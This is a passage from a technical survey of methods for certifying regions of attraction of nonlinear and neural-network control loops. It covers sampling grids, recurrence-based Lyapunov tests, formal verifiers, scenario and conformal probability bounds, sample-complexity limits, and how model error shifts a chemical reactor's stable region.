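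A general version of this idea comes from Bobiti and Lazar (2016), in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*. At each sample they compute a, the size of the gradient of F, and b, a bound on how much the second derivatives can add within the cell. They find b with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The cell passes if F(s) is below −(ar + b). For a plant that switches abruptly between equations, they add the largest jump in F to the margin. The cells then adapt to the results:

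1. Cover the search box with one cell and test it.
2. Keep each cell that passes.
3. Cut each failing cell in half along every axis, which gives 2ⁿ smaller cells for n state variables.
4. Test the new cells, and stop cutting when they reach a minimum size.

Each test uses only local quantities, so many processors can work on different cells at once.

In an example with two states, Bobiti and Lazar explored 2,012 samples, compared with 3,191 for an earlier version of their method. The earlier version used only squares, which overlapped because the search box was taller than it was wide, while the new one used rectangles with the same proportions as the box. Both versions used non-uniform grids. Their stopping rule allows seven halvings along each axis, so a uniform grid of the smallest cells would have 16,384 samples. The small cells were concentrated along the inner and outer edges of the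 verified zone, where the decrease barely exceeds the margin.

The choice of level also needs a margin. The level searches described earlier used the value of V at sampled states, so the level could be slightly too high. Bobiti and Lazar instead calculate the lowest value V could take anywhere in each failing cell and along the surface of the box, then choose the smallest result. This level is safe but can be lower than necessary. In an example with a minimum cell size of 0.1, it was 2.32, while the largest valid level was 2.805.

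Their local proofs are weaker than the rest of the method, because they checked them with a numerical optimiser that can miss a violation. For the two-state example, a short calculation fills the gap. The loop is

x₁ → x₁/2 + x₁² − x₂²

x₂ → −x₂/2 + x₁²

The linear part halves the distance from the setpoint, and the quadratic terms add at most √2 times the square of that distance. Any step that starts within 0.35 of the setpoint therefore brings the state closer, which covers the required radius of 0.1. In a three-state engine model, the optimiser could not confirm a local Lyapunov function. The optimiser was then used to clear the cells that had failed the margin test, so that result depends on it having missed nothing.

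### How the number of cells grows

A uniform grid with k samples per axis has kⁿ samples for n state variables. The 19 samples of the scalar example become 361 with two state variables, about 130,000 with four and 47 million with six. Halving the spacing multiplies the count by 2ⁿ. The margin also grows with n, because the corner of a cube with half-width h is h√n from its centre.

Refinement uses small cells only where large ones are insufficient, but halving one cell along each of six axes produces 64 new cells. Bobiti and Lazar acknowledge that their sample count grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With unlimited processors, the running time would depend only on the number of refinement levels, but the number of processors needed would grow exponentially.

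### Sets that trajectories revisit

Part of the difficulty comes from requiring V to decrease at every instant, which forces each sublevel set to be invariant. Recurrence is a weaker requirement. A set is recurrent with return time τ if every trajectory that starts in it keeps returning to it, each time within τ of the last, though it may leave in between.

The stable linear loop dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y shows the difference between invariance and recurrence. Its trajectories can move away from the setpoint before they return, so no disc around the setpoint is invariant. But every disc is recurrent, because after 3.6 time units every trajectory is closer to the setpoint than when it started. After 5 time units, its distance from the setpoint is at most 34 per cent of the original.

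Shen, Bichuch and Mallada (2022) show in *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* that, under mild assumptions, a recurrent set containing a stable equilibrium lies inside that equilibrium's region of attraction. Some extra assumption is necessary because, in the scalar example, the closed interval from −1 to 1 is recurrent and contains the stable setpoint, but its endpoints are also equilibria, so trajectories that start there never reach the setpoint.

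The algorithms of Shen and colleagues need no model of the plant. They simulate or record finite-length trajectories, look for initial states whose trajectories fail to return to the current set, and use these counterexamples to correct the set. Shen and colleagues bound the number of counterexamples the algorithms use and prove that the algorithms converge with probability one as the number of samples goes to infinity. After any finite number of trajectories, the current set may still contain an unsampled initial state whose trajectory fails to return.

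### Certifying a ball of starts with one trajectory

Four years later, *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada, 2026) closed this gap for loops with a known Lipschitz constant. Its recurrent Lyapunov function V may rise temporarily, but within time τ it must return to its starting value or lower at a moment when the state is inside the chosen set S. For exponential convergence at rate α, V must be at most e^(−αt) times its starting value at some time t up to τ.

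This resembles the condition that V decrease over several steps, but the engineer no longer has to find such a function. Siegelmann and colleagues prove that if the loop converges exponentially on S at rate λ, the plain distance from the setpoint satisfies the condition for any α below λ, provided τ is long enough.

To check a whole ball of starts at once, they simulate only its centre. Let L now be a one-sided Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, which means that two trajectories can move apart by a factor of at most e^(Lt) in time t. Put the setpoint at zero, and let x(t) be the trajectory that starts at x₀. All starts within r of x₀ pass if two conditions hold at the same time t, no later than τ:

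e^(αt) ( ‖x(t)‖ + r e^(Lt) ) ≤ ‖x₀‖ − r

sd(x(t), S) + r e^(Lt) ≤ 0

The left side of the first condition is the farthest any trajectory from the ball can be from the setpoint at time t, scaled up by the required decay. The right side is the closest to the setpoint that any of them can start. In the second condition, sd is the distance to the edge of S, negative inside S, so the condition ensures that all trajectories from the ball are inside S at time t. If S is a ball around the setpoint, the first condition implies the second.

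In the scalar example, with S running from −0.9 to 0.9, L is 1.43. A trajectory from 0.6 reaches 0.349 after 0.7 time units, and in that time the distance between neighbouring trajectories can grow by up to a factor of 2.72. For r = 0.05, the largest possible state is then 0.349 + 0.136 = 0.485. This is below the smallest start, 0.55, so every start from 0.55 to 0.65 passes for a small enough α. For r = 0.1, the test fails at every t, although all the starts from 0.5 to 0.7 return.

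### Layers of cells and the sample bound

The test leaves out a small ball of radius ε around the setpoint. It shows that every trajectory from S enters this ball and then stays within a somewhat larger distance of the setpoint. To conclude that the trajectories converge, the engineer needs a terminal set that contains the ball.

Next to the excluded ball, the test can succeed only if r is smaller than ε. With d state variables, covering a region of radius R takes on the order of (R/ε)^d balls of that size. For R = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4,900 balls in two dimensions and 118 billion in six. Siegelmann and colleagues therefore use larger cells farther out, arranged in layers around the setpoint. Each layer has 3^d − 1 cells, which are three times as wide as those in the layer inside it. If distance is measured by the largest coordinate, four layers cover the region. The algorithm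 splits each cell that fails the test into 3^d smaller ones.

If L is zero or positive, the first condition cannot hold for any cell in the starting grid, because the allowance r e^(Lt) alone is at least as large as the right-hand side. Every cell then has to be split at least once, which in six dimensions gives more than 530,000 cells per layer.

Their bound on the number of trajectories makes the growth explicit. Suppose that ‖x(t)‖ ≤ C e^(−λt) ‖x₀‖ for every start in the region, and let β = (λ − α)/(λ + L), with α chosen so that β lies between 0 and 1. The number needed is at most

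N = 3^(d+1) · (de/β) · (2 + C^((1−β)/β))^(d/β) · ln(R/ε)

where e is Euler's number. The inner radius appears only in the logarithm, so making ε ten times smaller raises the bound above by 54 per cent, whereas a uniform grid in six dimensions would need a million times as many balls. The dimension appears in the exponents. With C = 1 and β = 0.5, N is about 100,000 for two state variables and 160 billion for six. Certifying a rate closer to the true one lowers β, and with β = 0.25 the two-dimensional bound rises to 16 million.

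### Comparisons with other methods

Siegelmann and colleagues compared their algorithm with SOSTOOLS, a program for sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial written as a sum of squares cannot be negative, so programs of this kind can search for a polynomial Lyapunov function and prove its properties at the same time. The test systems had two or three states and randomly drawn quadratic terms.

| States | Strength of quadratic terms | Certified rate, recurrence | Certified rate, sum of squares | Seconds, recurrence | Seconds, sum of squares |
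|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.422 | 0.360 | 8.3 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.442 | 0.247 | 37.9 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.336 | 0.223 | 102.6 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.309 | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 88.4 | 276 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.213 | 130.8 | 633 |

Recurrence certified a faster rate than the other method in all six cases. It took much longer to run with two states but less time with three, where its speed advantage grew with the strength of the nonlinearity. Three states are too few to show which method would scale better to a plant with six states.

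A second experiment used groups of three to seven coupled oscillators that synchronize. The state is the two to six phase differences from the last oscillator. The set S is built in two passes rather than fixed in advance. The first pass collects cells that satisfy the first condition, and the second removes those whose trajectories do not end inside the collection. As described, the algorithm does not retest cells accepted early in the second pass after others are removed. An engineer who wants the guarantee for the final set should therefore repeat the second pass until it removes nothing.

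Siegelmann and colleagues simulated 20,000 random starts for 50 time units and counted those that ended within 0.05 of the setpoint, to estimate how much of the region the certified set leaves out. They compared the certified volume with the simulated estimate for zero to six rounds of splitting and concluded that the method certifies large regions. With 20,000 starts, the standard error of the simulated fraction is at most 0.35 percentage points. The certified share would stay below 100 per cent even with unlimited splitting, because starts near the edge of the region take longer than any fixed τ to make progress.

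The allowance for neighbouring trajectories also grows quickly in the oscillator example. For three oscillators, L was about 13.3 and the horizon τ was 1.25, so the factor e^(Lt) grows from 3.8 at t = 0.1 to 17 million at t = τ. Therefore, only short stretches of each trajectory can certify a cell of useful size.

### When the controller is a neural network

The covering examples so far had known equations and no neural controller. A learned policy makes the Lipschitz constant much harder to obtain. The usual bound, the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices, can be far above the true value. For example, two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can compute x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 2. A network with ten layers of this kind still computes x, but the product is 1,024.

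With the margin rule, a constant 1,024 times too large requires cells 1,024 times smaller along every axis. In the recurrence test, the allowance grows exponentially with the constant L. The coolant temperature enters the reactor's heat balance with a coefficient of 2.092, so overestimating the policy's slope by 10 kelvin per kelvin can raise the bound on L by about 21 per minute. Over six seconds, that increase multiplies the allowance by about eight.

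Loose constants also limit methods that work without the plant's equations. *Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru, 2025) assumes only some measured rates of change and a Lipschitz bound M. The rate at any other state can then be any value that differs from each measured rate by at most M times the distance to the state where it was measured. In one example, a scalar system has measured rates of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 at x = −1, 0 and 1, and the target is for x to be within 0.25 of zero after one time unit.

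The true system achieves this from any start within 0.34. With the correct bound, M = 1, the data guarantee it only for starts within 0.092, because the rate could be as high as x. With M = 2, the data guarantee it only for starts within 0.034. Khattabi and colleagues report the same difficulty for outer estimates, where a very high M gives too little information, and suggest using separate constants for different parts of the state space.

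Estimating the constant from the samples can make it too small, because the steepest slope between samples cannot exceed the true constant. In the scalar grid, the steepest slope between neighbouring samples is 1.53, while the true maximum is 2.23. Using 1.53 would lower the margin to 0.0765, and the sample at 0.2 would pass with F = −0.0768. This would be harmless because V does decrease there. But a network with a narrow spike between two samples could pass in the same way while V rises inside the cell, so a check that uses an estimated constant does not prove that V decreases between the samples.

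### Formal verifiers

Formal verifiers avoid the single constant by bounding F over a whole cell. The simplest method, interval propagation, carries a range of values through each operation. In the scalar example, for x between 0.15 and 0.25, −2x² is at most −0.045 and 2x⁴ is at most 0.008, so F is at most −0.037. The cell passes, although it failed the margin rule. With the same grid spacing of 0.1, every cell up to 0.9 passes except the one around zero.

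Interval propagation produces wider ranges at each layer of a deep network because it does not account for all the units depending on the same state. Bound propagation, the method used by the program α,β-CROWN, instead keeps upper and lower bounds that are linear in the state, and splits a cell when the bounds are inconclusive. Satisfiability solvers, mentioned earlier as a source of counterexamples for training, are another option.

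Mixed-integer optimisation represents each ReLU unit exactly, with a yes-or-no variable for any unit that could be on or off within the cell. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) combines it with α,β-CROWN bounds on the known plant equations to check neural controllers cell by cell. After verifying a training box, the method adds rings of cells around it until one fails, without retraining. For a pendulum, this raised the mean certified area of the best candidate from 132 to 821.

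Ledesma Martin and Pauli's controllers act in discrete steps, so a state could jump over the edge of a sublevel set. They therefore enlarge the verified box until it contains every possible next state, and choose a level below the lowest value of V in the added border. Both of their plants have only two state variables. Because the verification excludes a neighbourhood of the setpoint, the proof alone shows only that trajectories end up near the setpoint.

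Exact enumeration uses the fact that a ReLU candidate V is affine on each of many polyhedral pieces. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all the pieces and checks them in parallel. On each piece, V is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so the verifier only has to bound the closed-loop equations. The excluded zone around the setpoint extends just 10⁻⁶ in each coordinate.

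The method handled an epidemic model with ten states in 77 seconds, but that model has no neural controller. The largest system it handled with a neural controller was a two-joint robot arm with four states, which took 3,194 seconds. Three competing tools failed on the arm or ran out of time. Formal verification can go beyond the four states in this benchmark, since Long and colleagues verified a planar quadrotor with six. But no method is likely to avoid the growth in computing time altogether. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that even checking whether a ReLU candidate is positive away from the setpoint is co-NP-complete, so an algorithm that ran in polynomial time on every network would disprove the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

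They also present the whole box they check as certified, and count its size as an advantage over methods that certify a sublevel set. This is justified for the epidemic model, because the infected shares always stay between 0 and 1 and no trajectory leaves the box. But the arm leaves its box immediately if a joint starts at its limit and moves outwards, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next. So for the arm, the engineer still has to find the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the box and report that as the inner estimate.

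## Statistical bounds on an estimated region

Proving that V decreases at every state between the samples becomes impractical beyond a few state variables. A statistical bound takes much less computation because it only limits how much of the estimated region is wrong, and doesn't prove that any particular state returns to the equilibrium.

### Fitting a region by scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation takes a condition that must hold in infinitely many cases, imposes it on a finite random sample, and bounds the probability that a new case violates it. For an inner estimate, the condition is that every non-returning state lies outside. Cunis applies this idea to starts labelled by the truncated-sum test, which counts a start as returning if the sum V_p is below a limit c_p:

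1. Draw random starts from a bounded box, simulate them, and collect N₁ returning and N₁ non-returning ones.
2. Fit a polynomial v to these starts. It should match V_p at the returning starts and not fall far below c_p at the others. The fit minimises the largest error.
3. Draw N₂ fresh non-returning starts and compute v at each.
4. Lower the level c until none of the fresh starts lies inside the set where v < c. This set is the estimate.

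The estimate excludes all the fresh starts by construction, but it may include other non-returning states. Let ε be the largest acceptable probability that a new non-returning start, drawn in the same way, falls inside. Cunis proves that the estimate meets this limit with a confidence of at least 1 − δ if

εN₂ ≥ (e/(e − 1)) ln(1/δ) ≈ 1.58 ln(1/δ)

Here δ is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading sample. With N₂ = 2,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is 13.8 and ε is about 1.09 per cent.

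The formula does not include the number of state variables or the degree of the polynomial, because step 4 adjusts only one number. The starts in step 3 must be fresh so that the polynomial does not depend on them.

A short calculation gives a tighter bound. Suppose v is below some level for exactly a share ε of the non-returning starts. The estimate includes more than this share only if v is above that level at all N₂ fresh starts, which has probability (1 − ε)^N₂. Setting this probability to one in a million gives ε = 0.69 per cent for 2,000 samples. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives the same law as a special case of scenario optimisation with one variable. It also shows that the included share, averaged over repeated draws of the samples, is 1/(N₂ + 1), or 0.05 per cent here.

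The number of simulations needed depends on how common non-returning states are. If 80 per cent of the states in the box fail to return, collecting 2,000 non-returning starts takes about 2,500 runs. If only 5 per cent fail, it takes about 40,000.

### Measured errors for two controllers

Cunis tested the method on the unstable two-state plant described earlier, with a linear controller whose output saturates. The polynomials had degree 4. Cunis repeated the estimate several times for each sample size and checked each result at 10,000 test points.

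| Fresh non-returning starts | Cunis's bound | Average from the exact law | Mean false inclusion | Mean false exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.93% | 0.50% | 0.40% | 4.73% |
| 500 | 4.37% | 0.20% | 0.19% | 3.89% |
| 1,000 | 2.19% | 0.10% | 0.09% | 4.53% |
| 2,000 | 1.09% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 4.41% |

The measured errors are shares of all test points, whereas the bound and the average are shares of only the non-returning points. The measured false-inclusion rate should therefore be slightly below the average, and it is. Most of the gap between 1.09 and 0.04 per cent comes from allowing the bound only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Among the repeated estimates at the largest sample size, the highest false-inclusion rate was 0.13 per cent.

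Adding samples hardly changes false exclusion, because a polynomial of degree 4 can match the region's boundary only approximately. In the predictive-control example, Cunis kept N₁ at 1,500 and N₂ at 3,000 and raised the degree from 2 to 4, 6 and 8. Mean false exclusion fell from 11.85 per cent to 5.76, 3.27 and 1.60 per cent, so the estimate recovered more of the region, while mean false inclusion stayed between 0.02 and 0.04 per cent.

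The proved bound on false exclusions, by contrast, rises from 2.41 per cent at degree 2 to 25.19 per cent at degree 8, because it grows with the number of coefficients in the fit. That number also grows with the state dimension. By Cunis's formula, a polynomial of degree 4 in six variables would need about 126,000 samples for a 1 per cent bound on false exclusions. A poor fit doesn't invalidate the bound on false inclusions, but it can leave the estimate much smaller than the true region.

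Both published estimates are two-dimensional and neither controller is a neural network, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for a learned controller with many states. The bound requires only labels and independent samples. A starting state that returns too slowly to pass the truncated-sum test counts as non-returning, which makes the estimate more conservative.

### Converting between two error rates

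Cunis's theorem bounds the share of non-returning states that fall inside the estimate. An engineer usually wants to know the share of states inside the estimate that fail to return. Cunis states the method's aim in terms of this second share, but the proof doesn't bound it.

The two rates can differ widely. Suppose that 80 per cent of a box fails to return, that the estimate covers 15 per cent of the box, and that 1 per cent of the non-returning states lie inside it. Out of 10,000 uniform points in the box, 8,000 fail to return and 80 of these are inside the estimate. The estimate contains 1,500 points in total, so 5.3 per cent of them fail. In general,

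failure rate inside the estimate = ε × (share of the box that fails) / (share of the box inside the estimate)

The bound can become useless when the estimate is small relative to the box. If the estimate covers 1 per cent of the box and 99 per cent of the box fails to return, an ε of 1 per cent allows a failure rate of 99 per cent inside the estimate. The region that Li and colleagues found for a pole on a cart was even smaller, filling less than 1 per cent of the training box. A tighter box lowers the failure rate that the same ε allows inside the estimate, but it must still contain the whole estimate, because the samples provide no evidence about states outside the box.

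### Held-out samples drawn inside the region

An engineer can bound the failure rate inside an estimate directly by fixing the estimate, then drawing new random starts from inside it and simulating them. The binomial limits described earlier then apply. If none of M runs fails, the failure rate is at most about ln(1/δ)/M with confidence 1 − δ. For 1,000 runs at 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is 0.30 per cent with no failures and 0.63 per cent with two.

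The engineer can usually draw the starts easily by sampling states from the box and keeping those where v < c. Rejected states need no simulation. When the estimate is an ellipsoid in n dimensions, the engineer can avoid rejection by generating states on its boundary with the formula given earlier and multiplying each by u^(1/n), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The power 1/n puts the right share of samples near the boundary, where most of the volume lies in high dimensions.

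With the proportions in the example above, suppose the engineer wants at most 1 per cent of the states inside the estimate to fail, and accepts a one-in-a-million chance that this bound is wrong. Deriving the bound from the share of non-returning states requires an ε of 0.19 per cent, which takes about 7,400 non-returning starts and therefore about 9,200 runs. Testing the estimate directly takes 1,375 runs if all of them return. The direct test only checks a given region, whereas Cunis's procedure also shrinks the region to exclude the failures it finds. An engineer can use the procedure to choose the level and the direct test to check the resulting region.

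*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compared a scenario method with held-out testing for estimating reachable sets. A reachable set contains all the states a system can occupy at a given time. The scenario method used all 3,000 samples to build the set, then repeated the optimisation without each sample in turn to count how many affected the result. The held-out method divided the same number of samples between building and testing. Both methods bounded the probability that a sampled state falls outside the estimated set, and each bound had a one-in-a-billion risk of failing.

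For a chaotic oscillator, an even split of the samples gave a bound of 1.8 per cent in 10 to 15 seconds, compared with 3.5 per cent in 22 minutes for the scenario method. For a quadrotor with six states, the best split gave 1.9 per cent in under a minute, compared with 5.1 per cent in five and a half hours. Extreme splits worked badly. With only ten test samples for the oscillator, the bound was 87.4 per cent. When simulation takes little compute, an engineer can generate more test samples instead of splitting a fixed set.

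The same held-out samples can also test several candidate regions if the engineer lists them beforehand. Dividing δ by the number of candidates makes all the bounds hold at once. For 20 candidates at 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 clean runs in each region give a bound of 0.6 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for a single candidate. The engineer can then choose the largest region with an acceptable bound.

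Every such bound applies to the distribution from which the test's starting states were drawn. If real disturbances make no set of starting states more than five times as likely as the test distribution does, the real failure rate is at most five times the bound, so a bound of 0.3 per cent becomes 1.5 per cent. Without such a limit, a uniform test gives little information about the failure rate under disturbances that concentrate in one corner of the region.

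### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold by ranking scores on a set of calibration samples. For a region of attraction, the score can be the value of v at a non-returning start. The engineer collects m such starts and sets the level at the (r + 1)th smallest score, so r of the starts lie inside the estimate. A new non-returning start is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls inside the estimate with probability (r + 1)/(m + 1).

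With r = 0, this is the last step of Cunis's procedure. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove the general connection by treating the ranking as a one-variable scenario problem with r discarded samples. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the connection to more general ways of discarding samples, but describes this contribution as mainly interpretive. Whether a bound is called conformal or scenario-based therefore matters less than the kind of guarantee it gives.

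The basic conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. It requires only that the samples be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. With 99 non-returning starts and r = 0, the average probability of inclusion is 1 per cent, but 37 per cent of calibration sets produce a region whose probability of inclusion is higher. A guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn requires independent samples and a binomial calculation. With m = 2,000 and r = 19, the average is 1.0 per cent and the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about 1.4 per cent.

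The engineer also has to choose r before seeing the scores. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) show in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that using the observed number of errors instead loosens the conformal bound, because the bound then has to hold for every possible number at once. In their reachable-set example, the bound was 2.80 per cent with 1,500 samples, compared with 2.26 per cent for a held-out test. With 15,000 samples, the figures were 0.84 and 0.73 per cent. Dietrich et al. recommend held-out tests for tight bounds with few assumptions, and see conformal prediction as a way to adjust a poor initial set.

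Two recent applications show the limits of the guarantee. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) applies conformal prediction to stability and obtains a probability over starting states in a chosen domain and over a finite time. Because the calibration permits some violations, the result doesn't guarantee exponential stability with high probability even over that time. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) gives each whole trajectory a single score, so the number of calibration trajectories needed doesn't grow with the horizon. Its guarantee applies only to the starting distribution and policy that generated the data, so retraining the policy requires new calibration runs.

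### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory can bound the error of a trained Lyapunov candidate without held-out samples. Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, train V so that it satisfies a decrease condition with a margin γ along every one of n random trajectories. They then bound the probability that V violates the condition somewhere along a new trajectory. Apart from constants and a smaller term, the bound is

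k (ln n)³ / (γ² n)

where k is the number of parameters in V. The intuition is that a function with few parameters cannot fit many random trajectories by chance. The proof assumes that all trajectories stay in a bounded set, and that V and its gradient are bounded there.

This result shows how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but engineers can rarely get a usable number from it. The constants include Lipschitz bounds and one factor that the theorem leaves unspecified. Even if all of them and the margin were 1, bounding the error at 1 per cent for a network with 10,000 parameters would require about 12 billion trajectories.

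In their own experiments, Boffi and colleagues used held-out samples to test a candidate trained for a simulated four-legged robot, which a conventional controller returned to standing after a random push. With 50,000 trajectories for training and another 10,000 for testing, the median upper limit on the violation rate was 1.11 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. When they held back a tenth of the 50,000 for testing, the limit was 1.99 per cent. A violation here means that the candidate failed, not that the robot fell.

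The table compares what each method needs for a 1 per cent bound. Confidence is 95 per cent except for the conformal average.

| Method | What the 1% limits | Main assumptions | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Failures among states inside the estimate | Independent starts, fixed estimate | 299, all returning |
| Cunis's level adjustment | Share of non-returning states inside the estimate | Independent non-returning starts, fixed polynomial | 474 by Cunis's formula, 299 by the exact law |
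| Conformal average | The same share, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable non-returning starts, fixed polynomial | 99 |
| Boffi and colleagues' theorem | Trajectories along which V violates its condition | Bounded trajectories, training with a margin | About 12 billion for 10,000 parameters, with all constants set to 1 |

### Small probabilities and large distances

None of these bounds limits how far a wrongly included state lies from the true region. In a ball-shaped estimate of radius 1 with d state variables, a smaller ball that contains a share ε of the volume has radius ε^(1/d). The 0.3 per cent bound from 1,000 runs without a failure therefore allows a ball of failing states with radius 0.05 in two dimensions and 0.38 in six.

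Dietrich and colleagues use this calculation in their 2025 paper to show why turning a probability into a certainty with a Lipschitz constant takes many samples. Suppose a function h should be at most zero everywhere, has Lipschitz constant L, and is positive on a share ε of the unit ball in d dimensions. Its largest value can still be Lε^(1/d). Reducing that value to γ takes on the order of (L/γ)^d samples. The number of samples grows at the same rate if they are placed deliberately instead of randomly, so the engineer might as well use the margin rule and obtain a proof.

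Boffi and colleagues face the same growth when they convert their probability into a statement about individual states. They assume that trajectories that start close together stay close, so the set of initial states cannot cross the edge of the region of attraction, where trajectories from opposite sides separate. Under this assumption, V decreases everywhere in a slightly smaller set except within some distance ζ of the setpoint. If the initial states fill a ball of radius 1, this requires on the order of kζ^(−2p) trajectories, where k is the number of parameters and p is the number of state variables. With ζ = 0.1, that is 10,000 trajectories per parameter in two dimensions and a trillion per parameter in six.

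### A lower bound on the number of samples

In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) prove that no method can avoid this growth for reachable sets in the worst case. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance, which is at most r if every state of the true set lies within r of the estimate and every state of the estimate lies within r of the true set.

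In their setting, independent random starts come from a set with the same volume as a ball of radius R. The closed-loop equation has Lipschitz constant L, and the method observes only the states at time T. The set of starts also has to be free of thin spikes. More exactly, every start must lie in some ball of radius r₀ inside the set. If the number of samples is below

N = (e^(LT) R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1)

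then for every method there is an admissible system on which its error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. The theorem also requires R to be at least 4r₀ and r to be small enough relative to r₀.

With LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 213 samples for two state variables and 7.3 million for six. Setting r₀ = 2r satisfies both conditions.

The proof uses two large balls of initial states, each with a small hole in a different place. Nearly all samples look the same in both cases, so no method can reliably tell the cases apart until a sample lands in one of the two places where a hole could be. The flow can stretch distances by a factor of e^(LT), so a hole that is small at the start can be large by time T.

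Liu and colleagues also give an upper bound for methods whose estimate contains every observed state. With uniform sampling and the same values, about 163,000 samples in two dimensions and 58 trillion in six are enough to ensure that every reachable state lies within r of the estimate. As r shrinks, the two bounds grow at nearly the same rate, but their constants differ by a factor of 2^(3n+1), so they can't be used to predict how many samples a particular plant needs.

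### What carries over to regions of attraction

The gap between probability and distance applies fully here. The number of random starts needed to hit a small pocket of failing states also grows as (R/r)ⁿ.

The factor e^(nLT) does not carry over directly, because it arises when the method uses states observed at time T and has to be accurate there, whereas a label of "returned" or "failed" describes the starting state. The factor can reappear in the constraint-respecting region, because the only trajectories that enter a forbidden patch of radius r at time T may be those that start in a patch of radius re^(−LT).

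In continuous time, the holes in the proof must also have a different shape, because a region of attraction can't surround an isolated hole. If every state on a sphere returns to the setpoint, the flow eventually carries the whole sphere into a small neighbourhood of the setpoint. The states inside can't cross the sphere, so they return too. Non-returning states can still form a pocket connected to the outside by a narrow channel, and random samples can miss this pocket just as easily as an isolated hole. Isolated holes are possible with a controller that acts in discrete steps.

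The upper bound is harder to transfer because an engineer can choose a set of starts without thin spikes, but the plant and controller determine the shape of the region of attraction. If the region has long tentacles like those of the oscillator ring, it may violate the condition on r₀.

The lower bound covers independent samples only. Liu and colleagues therefore tested adaptive sampling separately, by simulating robot arms with two to four joints under a conventional tracking controller. Their adaptive method used earlier results to move the starts towards poorly covered parts of the reachable set. From the fitted slopes, halving the error requires the following increases in the number of samples:

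| State variables | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Over the range they tested, the fitted slope is steeper for adaptive sampling, which suggests that its advantage grows with the number of samples. But the number of samples needed to halve the error still rises with the number of state variables under both methods, and the experiment doesn't establish a lower limit for adaptive sampling.

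## How simulator error, disturbances and noise change the region

The proofs, counts and statistical bounds described so far apply to a simulated loop. The real plant has slightly different parameters, slower actuators and noisier measurements, so its region of attraction has a different boundary, and simulating more initial states in the same model doesn't show where that boundary is.

### How the reactor's edge moves

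The coldest coolant can hold the reactor at 355 K only up to about 0.51 mol/L, the concentration given earlier, so the constraint-respecting region cannot include higher concentrations at that temperature. The heat balance shows how this limit changes with the plant.

| Change to the plant | Highest c_A at which the coolant can hold 355 K |
|---|---|
| None | 0.509 |
| Feed 5 K warmer | 0.492 |
| Coolant no colder than 290 K | 0.474 |
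| Reaction 10% faster | 0.463 |
| Jacket transfers 10% less heat | 0.460 |
| Warmer feed, faster reaction and weaker jacket together | 0.403 |

Parameter errors can also move the equilibrium. Suppose the controller sets the coolant temperature to T_c = 300 − 2(T − 350), limited to between 285 and 315 K. If deposits on the jacket wall cut heat transfer by 10 per cent, the reactor settles at about 353.5 K instead of 350 K. If they cut it by 20 per cent, the only equilibrium is an unstable one near 375 K, and the reactor cycles without settling. A lasting rise of 5 K in the feed temperature moves the steady state to about 351.4 K. A short pulse in the feed moves the state rather than the equilibrium, and the reactor recovers if the state is inside the region when the pulse ends.

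Lag in the coolant system has a more abrupt effect. If the coolant approaches its commanded temperature gradually, its actual temperature becomes a third state. In the linearised three-state loop, the setpoint is stable only if the lag's time constant is below about 9 seconds. A pure delay of about 9 seconds also makes the setpoint unstable. A simulation without lag still gives a region of attraction, but on a real plant with that much lag or delay, nearly every start close to the setpoint would move away from it. Delay also enlarges the state, because the controller's recent actions have not yet reached the plant. With a digital controller, a delay of five control intervals adds five stored values of the coolant temperature, and each start has to specify them.

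Measurement error affects the reactor through the controller. With the rule above, a thermometer that reads 1 K too high makes the reactor settle about 1.2 K too low. A learned policy can be much steeper in places. If its output changes by 10 K for each kelvin of measured temperature, an error of 0.5 K changes the coolant temperature by 5 K, which heats or cools the tank at about 10 K per minute.

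### Disturbances that never stop

Schoellig and colleagues collect model error and outside disturbances in one term, w, and describe their effect with input-to-state stability. A loop has this property if

‖x_k − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − x̄‖, k) + γ(largest ‖w‖ so far)

where x̄ is the setpoint. The term β shrinks to zero as the step number k grows, and γ grows with the size of the disturbance. The state therefore ends up near the setpoint, at a distance that depends on how strong the disturbance is.

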